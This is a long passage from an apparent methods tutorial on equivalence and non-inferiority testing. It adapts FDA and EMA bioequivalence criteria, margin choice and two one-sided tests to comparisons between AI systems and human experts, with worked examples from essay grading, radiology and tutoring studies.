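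For example, if the same human baseline has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and an AI scores exactly 60 every time, the squared difference in means is 100. The AI's variance is zero and the human variance is 100, so the variance term is −100. The population criterion is therefore 0, the value for two identical products. An AI that always scored 65 would get −0.75, which counts as better than identical.

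The arithmetic works because a steady 60 is, on average, no further from a randomly chosen human score than one human score is from another. Whether a lower but steadier score is acceptable depends on the use. A client who fears a disaster might prefer the steady 60, which never falls below 50, to the human work. But over many pieces of work, random variation tends to cancel out and the 10-point shortfall remains.

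The same thing happens with drugs, where a generic that varies less can have a larger difference in average level. Suppose the original's level in a person varies by about 20% from dose to dose, and there is no subject-by-product interaction. Under the 2001 individual criterion, a generic with the same variation could have an average level up to 37% higher than the original's. If the generic varied half as much, its average could be up to 43% higher. The FDA therefore also required the estimated ratio of averages to lie between 80% and 125%. That rule limits the difference in averages, but a generic that varies less could still pass with a larger subject-by-product interaction.

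### How regulators use the three notions today

Schall and Endrenyi report that the FDA dropped individual bioequivalence from its next guidance, in 2003, and returned to comparing averages. Critics had questioned the need for longer and more complicated studies, and noted that nobody had published a case of clinical failure with a generic that had passed on average. One called individual bioequivalence a theoretical solution to a theoretical problem. Schall and Endrenyi find the lack of reported failures persuasive, because the US drug market is so competitive and litigious that someone would have publicised any. They make an exception for some drugs, such as those that suppress the immune system, whose safety is particularly sensitive to how patients take them.

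In its 2022 draft revision of *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, FDA described the individual approach as "not currently used in the regulatory setting". By then, population bioequivalence was used mainly in laboratory tests that measure the product itself, such as a nasal spray, rather than blood levels.

The final version, FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2026), replaced the 2001 text in May 2026. It makes recommendations on average and population bioequivalence (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finalizes two guidances for industry on establishing bioequivalence*). According to FDA's official notice (2026), it also gives more detail on population bioequivalence and a modified form of it, both of which the agency had previously explained only in guidance on particular products. For ordinary studies of blood levels, the agency recommends the average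 approach in a companion document, *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026) (an ANDA is an application to sell a generic).

Some drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, which means a small change in blood level can make treatment fail or cause serious harm. For some of these drugs, regulators in the US and China still use one part of the individual approach, the comparison of within-person variability, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*. To measure that variability, each volunteer takes each product twice. *Bioequivalence between innovator and generic tacrolimus in liver and kidney transplant recipients* describes a trial of this kind in transplant patients.

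The 2022 draft requires the generic to pass three FDA tests. The first is the ordinary test of averages, the second is the same test with limits that depend on the original's variability, and the third must show that the generic's within-person standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's. Because the generic must pass all three, low variability can't compensate for a difference in means. The draft's tests for these drugs set no limit on the subject-by-product interaction.

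### The same questions about an AI

The FDA's guidance covers only drugs, so it applies to AI by analogy. The natural choice is to treat a case, such as an essay or a scan, as the volunteer, the human baseline as the original drug, and the AI as the generic.

| Term | For a drug | By analogy, for an AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| m² | Squared difference in average blood level | Squared difference in average score |
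| V_T − V_R | Difference in total variance | Difference in the variance of all results |
| D | Variation between people in the generic–original difference | Variation between cases in the AI–human difference |
| W_T − W_R | Difference in variance from dose to dose | Variance between AI runs on one case, minus variance between people on that case |

A company that has never had its contracts reviewed is like the new patient. It can start with either lawyers or an AI if both produce the same range of quality. A company with years of decisions based on lawyers' reviews is more like the patient who switches, because it may need the AI to reach the same verdict as the lawyers on each contract.

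The AI that scores 75 or 25 shows why a researcher making a population claim should look beyond the variance. Its variance is 225, against 100 for people, so the population criterion gives (0 + 225 − 100) / 100 = 1.25. This is below the limit of 2.089 for laboratory tests in the FDA's 2022 draft, although that limit is for drug measurements on a logarithmic scale and does not apply to exam scores. Even requiring equal variances would not be enough. If the human standard deviation were also 15, people would score below 30 about 0.4% of the time, and the AI would still score 25 in one case out of ten. The simplest remedy is to choose a score that counts as failure and compare how often the AI and the people fall below it.

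The FDA has faced a similar problem with drug particle sizes, which can cluster around several values. Its 2022 draft describes a method that measures the distance between whole distributions without assuming a shape for them. A researcher could do the same with scores, but detecting rare failures takes a large sample with any method. If the AI produced only 20 pieces of work, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the AI would look perfectly consistent and 5 points better than people.

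AI studies also often leave out the variation between runs. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) notes that machine-learning researchers have applied the standard equivalence test to items or annotations without accounting for differences between runs. Retraining a model changes its scores, so a result from one training run may not hold for the next. A study with a single run can't estimate W_T in the FDA's criteria. The paper proposes a protocol for comparisons with two to five runs per method.

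The case-by-case claim is the most demanding. Suppose an AI and human graders mark the same essays, with the same average mark. Each essay has an average mark from the humans and another from the AI. Both sets of averages have a standard deviation of 10 across essays, and the correlation between them is 0.8, so the interaction D is 2 × 0.2 × 100 = 40. Marks for the same essay have a standard deviation of 4, both between human graders and between runs of the AI. The AI is equivalent on average and in distribution, because its marks have the same mean and spread as the humans' marks. But it typically differs from a human grader on the same essay by about 8.5 points, while two human graders differ by about 5.7. The individual criterion is 40 / 16 = 2.5, just over the FDA's old limit.

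Now suppose the AI gives each essay the same mark on every run, equal to the average of its earlier marks for that essay. W_T falls from 16 to 0, and the criterion falls to (40 − 16) / 16 = 1.5, which is well inside the limit. The typical gap between the AI and the human graders does shrink, from 8.5 points to 7.5. But the AI still marks the same essays too high and the same essays too low, and repeating the grading would no longer show any uncertainty about them. Software can easily be more consistent than people, so a researcher who adapts the individual criterion to AI should set a separate limit on D. A later section explains a related coefficient that researchers have used for AI measurements.

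A similar comparison appears in research on seizures in newborn babies, where experts reading brain recordings disagree and no objective answer exists. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025) describes tests of whether an AI falls within the range of variation among experts. One test measures how well the experts agree with one another, then replaces an expert with the AI and measures agreement again. In its original version, the AI passes if the 95% interval for the change in agreement includes zero for at least one of the replaced experts. That rule has the same flaw as any claim of "no significant difference", and it gives the AI several chances to pass.

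A study has to show that D is low before claiming that an AI and a human grader are equivalent case by case. The history of generic drugs is a weak reason to skip this step. A generic delivers the same molecule as the original, so there is little reason for it to suit some patients and not others, but an AI and a human grader may reach their marks in quite different ways.

A better reason to do without the individual claim is that the human baseline can be wrong. The original drug is the right standard because clinical trials have shown that it works at the levels it produces. Human graders and doctors make mistakes, and an AI that corrects some of them will have a higher D than one that copies them. When D is large on a task with right answers, researchers should check whether the AI or the people were right where they differ. When other decisions depend on the human results, as when a person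 measures a tumour in January and an AI measures it in June, a large D is a problem whoever is right.

Switching also happens between AI systems. Liu and colleagues describe a similar risk with generic drugs, which they call "biocreep". Several generics can each be equivalent to the original but be at opposite ends of the permitted range, so a patient who switches from one to another may experience a substantial change. Similarly, two AI models each within 5 points of the human baseline could be almost 10 points apart. If a hospital validates two models against its doctors and later replaces one with the other, it has not shown that the models are equivalent to each other.

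## Choosing the margin

The 5-point margin in the earlier examples was arbitrary. A real study needs a reason for its margin, because the margin can decide the result. Suppose the interval for the difference between an AI and the human baseline runs from −4 to +1 points. The AI counts as equivalent with a 5-point margin but not with a 3-point margin. A generous margin lets almost any competent system pass, and Campbell and Gustafson cite a review of clinical trials that found many margins too large to be convincing. A strict margin requires more data, about four times as much each time the margin is halved.

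Researchers usually justify a margin by convention, by its consequences, by how much of a proven benefit it preserves, or by how much people differ among themselves.

### Convention

The best-known margin is the 80% to 125% range for the ratio of a generic drug's average blood level to the original's. FDA used these limits, which do not come from a calculation, for a broad range of drugs. It explained in a footnote to its 2022 draft guidance that they rest on a clinical judgment that regulators should keep products outside them off the market.

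The limits of 80% and 125% are symmetric as ratios, because 80% is 4/5 and 125% is 5/4. If a generic gives 80% of the original's level, the original gives 125% of the generic's, so the result is the same whichever product is the numerator. With limits of 80% and 120%, a generic at 82% of the original would pass, but the original, at 122% of the generic, would fail. Taking natural logarithms turns ratios into differences, and the limits become −0.223 and +0.223.

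The choice between a difference and a ratio matters for AI too. If experts get 90% of cases right, a 5-point margin lets the AI make 15 errors per 100 cases instead of 10. If experts get 98% right, the same margin lets it make 7 instead of 2, more than three times as many. Limits of 80% to 125% on the ratio of error rates would allow at most 12.5 errors when experts make 10, and 2.5 when they make 2. Five extra errors may do the same harm at either level, which favors the difference. But people who have cut their error rate to 2% probably did so because errors in their work are serious, which favors the ratio.

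Nobody can adjust a conventional margin to fit the results. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, that failed to show the drug controlled blood sugar better than another treatment. The manufacturer had not specified a non-inferiority margin, so the FDA's reviewer applied the standard one for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over several months. The 95% interval reached only 0.3, so the agency accepted non-inferiority. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that a test is valid if the margin is independent of the data, even if researchers did not specify it beforehand. In practice, a margin chosen late is believable only if it comes from an established standard or older evidence.

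A conventional margin can be wrong for a particular use. The 80% to 125% range for bioequivalence, for example, is too wide for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index. AI evaluation has no margin that is as widely accepted, so a researcher who borrows "5 points" from another paper adopts that paper's choice without the reasons behind it.

### Consequences

A margin based on consequences is the largest difference that would not change a decision. Suppose an AI could read a hospital's scans and save its radiologists 1,000 hours a year. The managers think this is worthwhile if the AI misses at most two more cancers a year than the radiologists do. If the scans include 100 cancers a year, the margin is 2 percentage points of sensitivity, the share of cancers found.

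This is the most relevant kind of margin, but people with different stakes will choose different margins. Campbell and Gustafson describe two large trials that compared ximelagatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, with the older drug warfarin. The researchers had set a margin of 2 percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events. If 3 patients in 100 had such an event on the old drug, this margin would allow almost 5 in 100 on the new one. Ximelagatran met the margin in both trials, but the FDA's advisers judged it too generous. The agency refused approval, partly for that reason and partly because of possible liver damage.

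A similar dispute arose over Avastin, a cancer drug used as a cheap substitute for Lucentis, which treats an eye disease. The trial comparing them set a margin of five letters in patients' vision scores. Some critics called the margin generous before the results came out, but many doctors had already switched their patients to Avastin because of its price.

The draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets out detailed requirements for margins. EMA published the draft for comment in November 2025, and comments closed on 31 May 2026. In August 2026, EMA's web page for the guideline still listed it as a draft and gave no final text. The draft does not cover bioequivalence studies of blood levels.

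EMA would require researchers to fix the margin in the study protocol and to explain the clinical and statistical reasons for it separately for each objective. For a claim of equivalence, the clinical reasons matter most. Researchers should cite earlier trials in which doctors judged a difference of a given size irrelevant, and they should consult experts or patient representatives if such evidence is scarce.

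The margin should also be smaller than the minimal clinically important difference, the smallest change that matters to patients. Campbell and Gustafson describe a trial of three-day and five-day courses of steroids for children with asthma that did not follow this rule. The researchers had not set a margin beforehand, and afterwards used their minimally important difference, 0.20 on a symptom score, as the margin. A difference just under 0.20 would have counted as negligible, even though the researchers considered a difference of 0.20 important.

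The managers accepted a loss of 2 points because they expected to save time. Under its draft, EMA would not let researchers widen a margin because of an advantage they merely assume. Researchers should demonstrate the advantage and weigh it against the loss afterwards. EMA also rejects an "arbitrary achievable margin". If the AI and the radiologists disagree about one cancer in ten, a study needs roughly 2,000 cancers, or 20 years of the hospital's cases, to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority at 2 points, even if both are equally good. The managers might be tempted to choose a 6-point margin, which needs only about 220 cancers. In this situation, EMA advises admitting that the study cannot establish the claim.

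### Keeping part of a proven benefit

Doctors often cannot ethically give patients a placebo when an effective drug exists. They can compare a new drug with the existing one instead, and set the margin so that a drug that passes must still be better than a placebo.

In EMA's worked example, earlier trials found that the existing drug beats placebo by 13 points, with a 95% interval from 10 to 16, so the cautious estimate of its benefit is 10 points. A new drug that is no more than 4 points worse keeps at least 6 of those 10, or 60%. EMA then imagines a trial in which the new drug scores 5 points better than the existing one, with an interval from −1 to +11. The lower end is above −4, so the new drug is non-inferior.

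This reasoning depends on the constancy assumption, that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. If patients or ordinary care have changed, its benefit may now be only 5 points, and a drug 4 points worse would barely beat placebo. Requiring the new drug to keep 60% of the benefit, rather than just beat placebo, is partly meant to guard against such changes.

Applying this argument to AI would require evidence of how much human experts improve outcomes compared with having no expert. Researchers can get this evidence for tutoring by comparing tutored pupils with untutored ones. If human tutors raise test scores by at least 10 points, an AI tutor shown to be within a margin of 4 points of them would raise scores by at least 6. Most AI studies measure the experts' accuracy but not the benefit of consulting them, so they can't justify a margin in this way.

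Even with good evidence, preserving a fraction of a benefit does not justify losing the rest. EMA points out that a drug's large effect does not make it acceptable for patients to lose a large part of it. If a treatment saves 50 lives per 100 patients, a margin that preserves 60% of the benefit allows up to 20 extra deaths per 100 patients.

When each new drug is compared with the previous one, the benefit can also shrink over successive trials. In EMA's example, the first drug's benefit is at least 10 points. A second drug within 4 points of it might have a benefit of only 6. If researchers then compare a third drug with the second, using the same margin, its benefit might be 2, and a fourth might be worse than placebo, even though each would have passed its trial. Recalculating the margin each time to keep 60% of the previous drug's benefit slows the decline but doesn't stop it. The guaranteed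 benefit still falls from 10 to 6, then to 3.6 and 2.2.

AI developers release new versions far more often than drug companies release new drugs, so small losses can add up faster. If a developer tests each version only against the previous one, with a 2-point margin, performance could fall by up to 10 points over five releases, even if every version passes its test. Comparing every version with the original human baseline prevents this. The developer also has to measure human performance again from time to time, since it changes as people get new tools.

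### Human variation

A margin can also depend on how much human results vary. Pharmacologists developed this approach for highly variable drugs, whose level in the same person changes by more than 30% from one dose to the next. According to *Evaluation of bioequivalence for highly variable drugs with scaled average bioequivalence*, such drugs often fail the ordinary test. They fail because variation widens the interval. In a study where 36 volunteers take each product once, a generic identical to the original has about an 85% chance of passing if the variation is 30%, and about a one-in-six chance if it is 50%.

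The remedy is reference scaling, which widens the limits in proportion to the original drug's own variation. Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, gives the FDA's criterion:

(μ_T − μ_R)² / σ_WR² < (ln Δ)² / σ_W0²

Here μ_T and μ_R are the average levels of the generic and the original on the logarithmic scale, and σ_WR is the standard deviation of the original's level within one person. Δ and σ_W0 are constants that the regulator sets. The largest difference the formula allows is ln Δ × σ_WR / σ_W0, so doubling the original's standard deviation doubles the margin. The table shows the limits for Δ = 1.25 and σ_W0 = 0.25.

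| Original's variation within a person (σ_WR) | Permitted ratio of averages |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 91% to 109% |
| 0.25 | 80% to 125% |
| 0.40 | 70% to 143% |
| 0.50 | 64% to 156% |

As the first row shows, scaling can also tighten the limits, and the FDA uses the same criterion for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index. The FDA included the method for both kinds of drug in its final guidance of May 2026. *Critical Remarks on Reference-Scaled Average Bioequivalence* (Schütz, Labes and Wolfsegger, 2022) notes that the recommended approaches differ between jurisdictions. The international council that harmonises drug rules is working on a shared guideline, with a public draft expected in June 2027, according to FDA slides.

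The same idea is attractive for AI because a fixed margin can set a standard that many people would fail. Suppose many teachers mark the same essays, and the teachers' average marks have a standard deviation of 3 because some are stricter than others. If the margin is 2 marks on either side of the overall average, about half the teachers fall outside it. It would be odd to reject an AI for being as strict as many of those teachers.

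Scaling the margin to the teachers' variation avoids this, but someone still has to choose the multiplier. With the constants in the table, the margin is 0.89 standard deviations, or 2.7 marks, and 37% of teachers fall outside it. With a margin of two standard deviations, or 6 marks, only about 5% do, but an AI stricter than about 97% of teachers could pass. "No more than we ask of people" could describe either rule, depending on whether "people" means typical teachers or nearly all of them.

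A more serious problem is that the test gets easier as the experts get worse. If another school has hurried, untrained markers whose averages have a standard deviation of 8, the same multiplier gives a margin of 7.1 marks. An AI that marks 5 points too high fails at the first school but passes at the second. With a fixed margin, erratic markers make equivalence harder to show because they widen the interval. With a scaled margin, the interval and the margin widen together. If an AI matches the teachers' average exactly, about a dozen teachers are enough to show it, whether the standard deviation of their averages is 3 marks or 30. A developer who wants a favorable result could therefore recruit careless experts or give them too little time.

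*The bioequivalence of highly variable drugs and drug products* distinguishes drugs whose levels naturally vary within a person from badly made products whose tablets differ from one another. Only natural variation is a good reason for wider equivalence limits. When an AI is compared with experts reading scans, the experts may likewise disagree because the scans are ambiguous or because the experts are rushed, poorly trained or using different definitions. Researchers can investigate this by giving the experts more time and clearer instructions. If the disagreement shrinks, the original spread was too large to base a margin on.

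The analogy with drugs is also weaker than it looks. Clinical trials have shown that a highly variable drug works despite its variation, so patients can evidently tolerate it. There is rarely similar evidence that patients can tolerate disagreement between experts. If two radiologists measure the same tumour very differently, one of them may be sending patients for the wrong treatment.

Experts can easily disagree by more than users can tolerate. Suppose doctors change a patient's treatment when a tumour grows by 5 millimetres, and the readers' measurements have a standard deviation of 6 millimetres. The scaled margin would be 5.4 millimetres, so an AI that reads tumours as 5 millimetres larger than the human readers do could pass. Switching to that AI would be enough by itself to change a patient's treatment, so its equivalence to the readers, though true, would be a poor reason to use it.

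A sensible rule is to use the scaled margin only up to a ceiling set by consequences. For highly variable drugs, US regulators scale the margin but also limit the estimated ratio of the generic's average to the original's, so that variability in the original can't justify approving a very different generic. If the experts' own variation exceeds the ceiling, the researcher should either improve the baseline, for example by averaging several readers, or drop the comparison with people and test the AI against what the task requires.

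The spread must also be known fairly precisely, which is difficult with three or four experts. Researchers usually estimate it in the same study, so a scaled margin depends on the data. The FDA's criterion treats σ_WR as an unknown, and the test allows for the uncertainty in its estimate. Researchers who calculate a margin from the observed spread and then treat it as fixed ignore that uncertainty. Later sections cover the formulas used in clinical laboratories and in tests for replacing human annotators.

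### Reporting the smallest margin instead

Some statisticians would do without a fixed margin, since every justification for one has weaknesses. Koobs and Koning (2026) argue in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* that researchers should report the smallest margin their data support and let readers judge whether it is small enough. If the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2 to +3 points, the researcher reports that the difference is less than 3 points in either direction.

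The guarantee is Pr(μ < Δ̂_α) ≥ 1 − α, where μ is the true size of the difference, Δ̂_α is the reported margin, and α is the accepted risk of error, usually 5%. If researchers always follow this procedure with α at 5%, the true difference will be smaller than the reported margin in at least 95% of studies. The margin changes from study to study, but α must stay fixed.

Their main argument is that Δ̂_α is more useful for making decisions than a pass at a fixed margin. Suppose the harm from a decision grows with the true difference. Someone who knows Δ̂_α can calculate the harm at that value, and the true harm will exceed it at most 5% of the time, whichever decision they make. If an AI's sensitivity is within 3 points of the radiologists', a hospital with 100 cancers a year can plan for at most 3 extra missed cancers, and a national programme with 10,000 can plan for at most 300. The two might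 reasonably decide differently. If they knew only that the AI "passed at 5 points", they could conclude only that the numbers were below 5 and 500.

Koobs and Koning accept that a fixed margin is right when the harm depends only on whether the difference is above or below a particular value. They think this is rare, because otherwise researchers would not find margins so hard to choose. That inference is doubtful, because a threshold can exist and still be hard to locate, as with the dose at which a drug becomes toxic.

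Readers may also want to compare the margins for several values of α before choosing one. With ordinary intervals this breaks the guarantee, because the choice then depends on the data. Koobs and Koning avoid this with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. For each possible margin, they calculate an e-value against the hypothesis that the difference is at least that large. The margin at level α is the smallest one whose e-value reaches 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level. A reader can then choose α after seeing the results, and the true error rate divided by the chosen α will still average at most 1.

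This freedom makes the margins wider. In one illustration, 40 measurements have an average difference of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary method gives a smallest margin of 0.31 at the 5% level, and a simple e-value gives about 0.41. Another advantage of e-values is that researchers can multiply them across independent studies to get a single combined margin.

The idea and the objections to it are older than the e-values. Campbell and Gustafson's warning about margins chosen to fit the data applies here, because a test that every study passes does not control false claims. They also cite the statistician Tie-Hua Ng, who in 2003 considered researchers testing a long series of ever narrower margins and claiming the narrowest one that passes. An identical second study would confirm that claim only about half the time, because its interval is as likely to be wider as narrower.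 EMA agrees in its draft that conclusions should typically rest on the margin set in advance and not on the observed interval, partly because testing a series of margins can increase the number of false claims when a trial also has secondary outcomes.

Koobs and Koning reply that these objections mistake the reported margin for a test. They think a procedure should be judged by how useful it is to people who make decisions, and that their guarantee is just as formal as the usual one. They are right about the mathematics, because Δ̂_α is the upper limit of a confidence interval and such limits are valid without a margin. Ng's 50% is also a less serious problem than it seems, since a study that barely passes a fixed margin has about the same chance of passing again. But the objections apply to anyone who reports the smallest margin and then calls the result "equivalent".

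Zhang, Hides and colleagues (2025), in *nnSAM2*, came close to this. Their AI outlines the muscles of the lower back on medical scans, and they compared its measurements with human ones on 1,219 scans. They describe using both tolerances set by experts and the smallest margin that would give equivalence, and they call the smallest margin the more objective standard. They give no figures for the experts' tolerances. The smallest margins ranged from 0.34% to 13.25% of the human measurement. In the abstract, they report that the measurements were "statistically equivalent", with p < 0.05, but the p-value at the smallest margin is always at the 5% threshold.

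On MRI scans of patients with back pain, the AI's muscle volumes were within 2% of the human ones. On one set of CT scans, the margins were about 12% and 13% for the two sides of the back. Zhang and colleagues attribute the wider CT margins to poorer contrast and greater disagreement between human observers. But the AI overestimated these volumes by about 11 and 13 millilitres, on muscles that measured about 100 millilitres, so nearly all of the margin is bias rather than random disagreement. The study also had only one set of human outlines for each scan, made by a trained annotator and corrected by a professor, so it could not measure how much observers disagree.

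Zhang and colleagues also compared muscle density on CT and found a margin of about 12% on one side, but a percentage of the average means little on a scale that sets water at zero. The margin is about 3 Hounsfield units, while the standard deviation across patients is nearly 15.

Even when a study reports the smallest margin, somebody must still judge whether it is small enough. Campbell and Gustafson think researchers are badly placed to do this because they have an incentive to publish, and recommend that an independent party set the margin. Regulators do this for drugs, and journal editors could do it for other research by reviewing the margin before a study begins. Developers who test their own AI systems have at least as strong an incentive to find equivalence. They could always publish the smallest margin, and use the word "equivalent" only when that margin is below a limit set by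 someone else.

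## Testing whether average performance is equivalent

Once researchers have fixed the margin, they usually use two one-sided tests (TOST) to decide whether the true difference between averages lies inside it. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits this procedure to the statisticians Schuirmann and Westlake and calls it the most common method for comparing two groups, although more powerful tests exist.

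### Two tests and one interval

As before, θ is the AI's performance minus the human baseline and Δ is the margin. A claim of equivalence can be false in two ways, and TOST turns each into a null hypothesis:

- H₀₁: θ ≤ −Δ (the AI is worse by the margin or more)
- H₀₂: θ ≥ Δ (the AI is better by the margin or more)

The researcher estimates the difference, θ̂, and its standard error, SE, and calculates a statistic for each hypothesis:

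T_L = (θ̂ + Δ) / SE

T_U = (θ̂ − Δ) / SE

T_L is the number of standard errors by which the estimate exceeds the lower margin. T_U is the same measure for the upper margin, so it is negative when the estimate is below that margin. In a large sample, an estimate falls more than 1.645 standard errors from the true value in a given direction only 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects H₀₁ if T_L is above 1.645, and H₀₂ if T_U is below −1.645. Small samples need a larger cut-off.

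Equivalence requires rejecting both null hypotheses. Rejecting only H₀₁ shows non-inferiority, and rejecting only H₀₂ shows that the AI is not better by the margin or more. TOST doesn't need the stricter thresholds that researchers normally use to limit false positives when they run several tests. The true difference cannot be both below −Δ and above Δ, so at most one null hypothesis is true. A false claim of equivalence requires rejecting that one, which happens at most 5% of the time. The p-value for the whole procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), which compares two methods of reading information out of a language model's internal state, reports this larger p-value.

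The interval rule from the earlier sections is the same test rearranged. T_L is above 1.645 exactly when θ̂ − 1.645 × SE is above −Δ, and T_U is below −1.645 exactly when θ̂ + 1.645 × SE is below Δ. So both tests reject exactly when the interval θ̂ ± 1.645 × SE lies between −Δ and Δ. This is a 90% interval, even though each test runs at the 5% level, because it leaves out 5% on each side. The 95% interval in EMA's draft corresponds to two tests at the 2.5% level.

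The procedure also works for ratios. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, which concerns whether medical models perform alike for different groups of patients, uses the null hypotheses that a relative risk is 0.80 or less and that it is 1.25 or more.

### A paired example

Suppose an AI and a human answer the same 400 tasks. The human gets 80% right and the AI 78%, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. Only the human is right on 11% of the tasks and only the AI on 9%, so their results differ on 20%. Each task scores +1 if only the AI is right, −1 if only the human is, and 0 otherwise. The scores average −0.02, which is the 2-point difference, and their variance is 0.20 − 0.02², or 0.1996. The standard error of the average is √(0.1996/400), about 2.23 points.

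T_L is then (−2 + 5)/2.23 = 1.34, which is too small to reject H₀₁. T_U is (−2 − 5)/2.23 = −3.13, which easily rejects H₀₂. We can rule out that the AI is 5 points better but not that it is 5 points worse, so the data do not show equivalence. The difference is also not significant in an ordinary test. The table gives the results for other numbers of tasks, with the same scores and rate of disagreement.

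| Tasks | 90% interval (points) | p for H₀₁ (AI worse by 5 or more) | p for H₀₂ (AI better by 5 or more) | p for "no difference" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | −7.2 to +3.2 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 400 | −5.7 to +1.7 | 0.09 | < 0.001 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | −4.3 to +0.3 | 0.02 | < 0.001 | 0.16 |
| 2,000 | −3.6 to −0.4 | 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.045 |

With 1,000 tasks, the study shows equivalence. With 2,000, it shows equivalence and also finds that the AI is significantly worse. The first section explains how both can happen.

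A study that fails to show equivalence has not necessarily shown a difference that matters. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026), which compares a faster and a slower way of running the same control software, therefore uses three verdicts. Two methods are equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin and different if the whole interval lies outside it. Any other result is inconclusive, as the 400-task study would be. The paper calculates the interval using Newcombe's method for paired right-or-wrong outcomes. In the 400-task example, this interval agrees with the simple one to a tenth of a point, but the simple formula is less reliable with small samples or scores close to 0% or 100%.

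The comparison needs fewer tasks if the AI and the human answer the same ones, because differences in difficulty between separate sets would add to the error. With separate sets, the AI and the human would each need to answer about 1,660 tasks to get an interval as narrow as 1,000 shared tasks give.

### How many tasks a study needs

If there is no true difference, the number of tasks needed is approximately:

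n = (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / Δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the task-by-task difference, which is the share of tasks on which only one side is right (0.20 in the example). z₁ is 1.645 for tests at the 5% level, and z₂ depends on the power, the chance that the study succeeds. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842 for non-inferiority and 1.282 for equivalence. The equivalence value is larger because the interval can extend past the margin on either side, so the 20% chance of failure is split between the two sides.

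With a 5-point margin, an equivalence test needs (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.20 / 0.05², or about 685 tasks, and a non-inferiority test needs about 495. At the stricter 2.5% significance level, the equivalence test needs about 840.

A study with 400 tasks would show equivalence only about 45% of the time even if the AI were exactly as good as the human. A study with fewer than about 217 tasks could never show equivalence, because the interval would be too wide to fit within the margin whatever the scores were. Researchers can calculate both figures before they collect any data.

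These figures assume that the true difference is zero, the most favourable case. If the AI is really 2 points worse, the true difference is only 3 points from the nearer equivalence margin, and 80% power requires about 1,370 tasks. The study with 1,000 tasks would then have had about a two-in-three chance of showing equivalence.

The number of tasks a study needs depends less on the AI's and the human's scores than on how often only one of the two is right. If that happens on 10% of tasks instead of 20%, the study needs half as many tasks. An AI that makes the same mistakes as the human is therefore easier to prove equivalent, which a later section examines.

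*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) shows that, at a typical sample size, the verdict can depend heavily on the margin. It compares six conditions for mathematics tutoring by language models, with 530 dialogues in each. Three of the 15 pairs of conditions are equivalent with a 5-point margin, and all 15 are with a 10-point margin. One pair differs by only 2.1 points, but its 90% interval runs from −2.0 to +6.2, which extends past the 5-point margin.

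### What counts as one observation

The formula assumes that every task gives independent information. Many studies have fewer independent observations than rows of data, and treating each row as independent makes the interval too narrow. This produces false findings of a difference in superiority tests and false findings of equivalence in equivalence tests.

Suppose the 1,000 tasks are questions about 100 reading passages, ten for each. If the AI misreads a passage, it will probably get several of its questions wrong. The effective number of observations is N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of questions, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between the AI–human differences on two questions from the same group. If ρ is 0.2, the 1,000 questions give about as much information as 357 independent ones. The interval widens from (−4.3, +0.3) to (−5.9, +1.9), and the study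 no longer shows equivalence. *MisconceptDialogue* raises this problem because its test treats 530 dialogues as independent, though they come from five models working through 106 scenarios.

Repeated runs of the same model are another kind of related data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether a prompt encouraging longer reasoning helps language models solve puzzles that require tracking a long series of changes. The prompt raised accuracy by about one point, and the two prompts were equivalent within 5 points by TOST. Each run covered thousands of puzzles, but the test used only the average from each run, which gave it three values per prompt.

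The test uses three pairs of averages from runs with a setting meant to make the model's answers repeatable. The averages therefore differed only because of small irregularities in servers and hardware, and their spread is little guide to how the prompts would compare on other puzzles. If the computation had been perfectly repeatable, the standard error would have been zero and any difference under 5 points would have passed. The higher cut-off for three pairs, 2.92 instead of 1.645, does not correct for this. Guo and his co-authors acknowledge the weakness and call the claim of equivalence "suggestive". They note that a paired test on the individual puzzles would be stronger, but they had not linked each puzzle's results across the two prompts.

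Treating tasks as the unit of analysis avoids this mistake, though it can leave few observations. *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared two ways for an AI agent to fix software faults, starting work directly or writing a plan first. Two models tried each of 40 tasks three times with each method, giving 240 attempts per method. The researchers averaged each method's six attempts at a task and ran TOST on the 40 differences, with a margin of 10 points. Under the tighter of two limits on how much text the agent could process, planning did 10 points worse.

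That estimate lies exactly on the margin, so T_L is zero and the p-value is 0.50. Counting the one attempt without a valid result as a success instead of a failure changes the p-value to 0.47. The study did not show equivalence, and it had little chance of doing so. The p-values imply a standard error of about 5.7 points, so the 90% interval extends about 9.6 points on either side of the estimate. Any estimate more than about half a point from zero would have failed the test. Running each task a hundred times would have reduced the noise within tasks but not the differences between them.

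The human baseline can also come from only a few people. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani et al., 2026) compared AI and human tutors who prepared students for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. Students took a test, spent an hour with a tutor, and took a second test with new questions. The analysis covers 2,383 students, but only nine human tutors worked on each section of the GRE, and together they taught 140 sessions. AI tutoring raised scores by 0.58 points less than human tutoring, with a 90% interval for the AI-minus-human difference from −2.18 to +1.03. This interval lies within the margin of 4.09 points, a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study reports equivalence.

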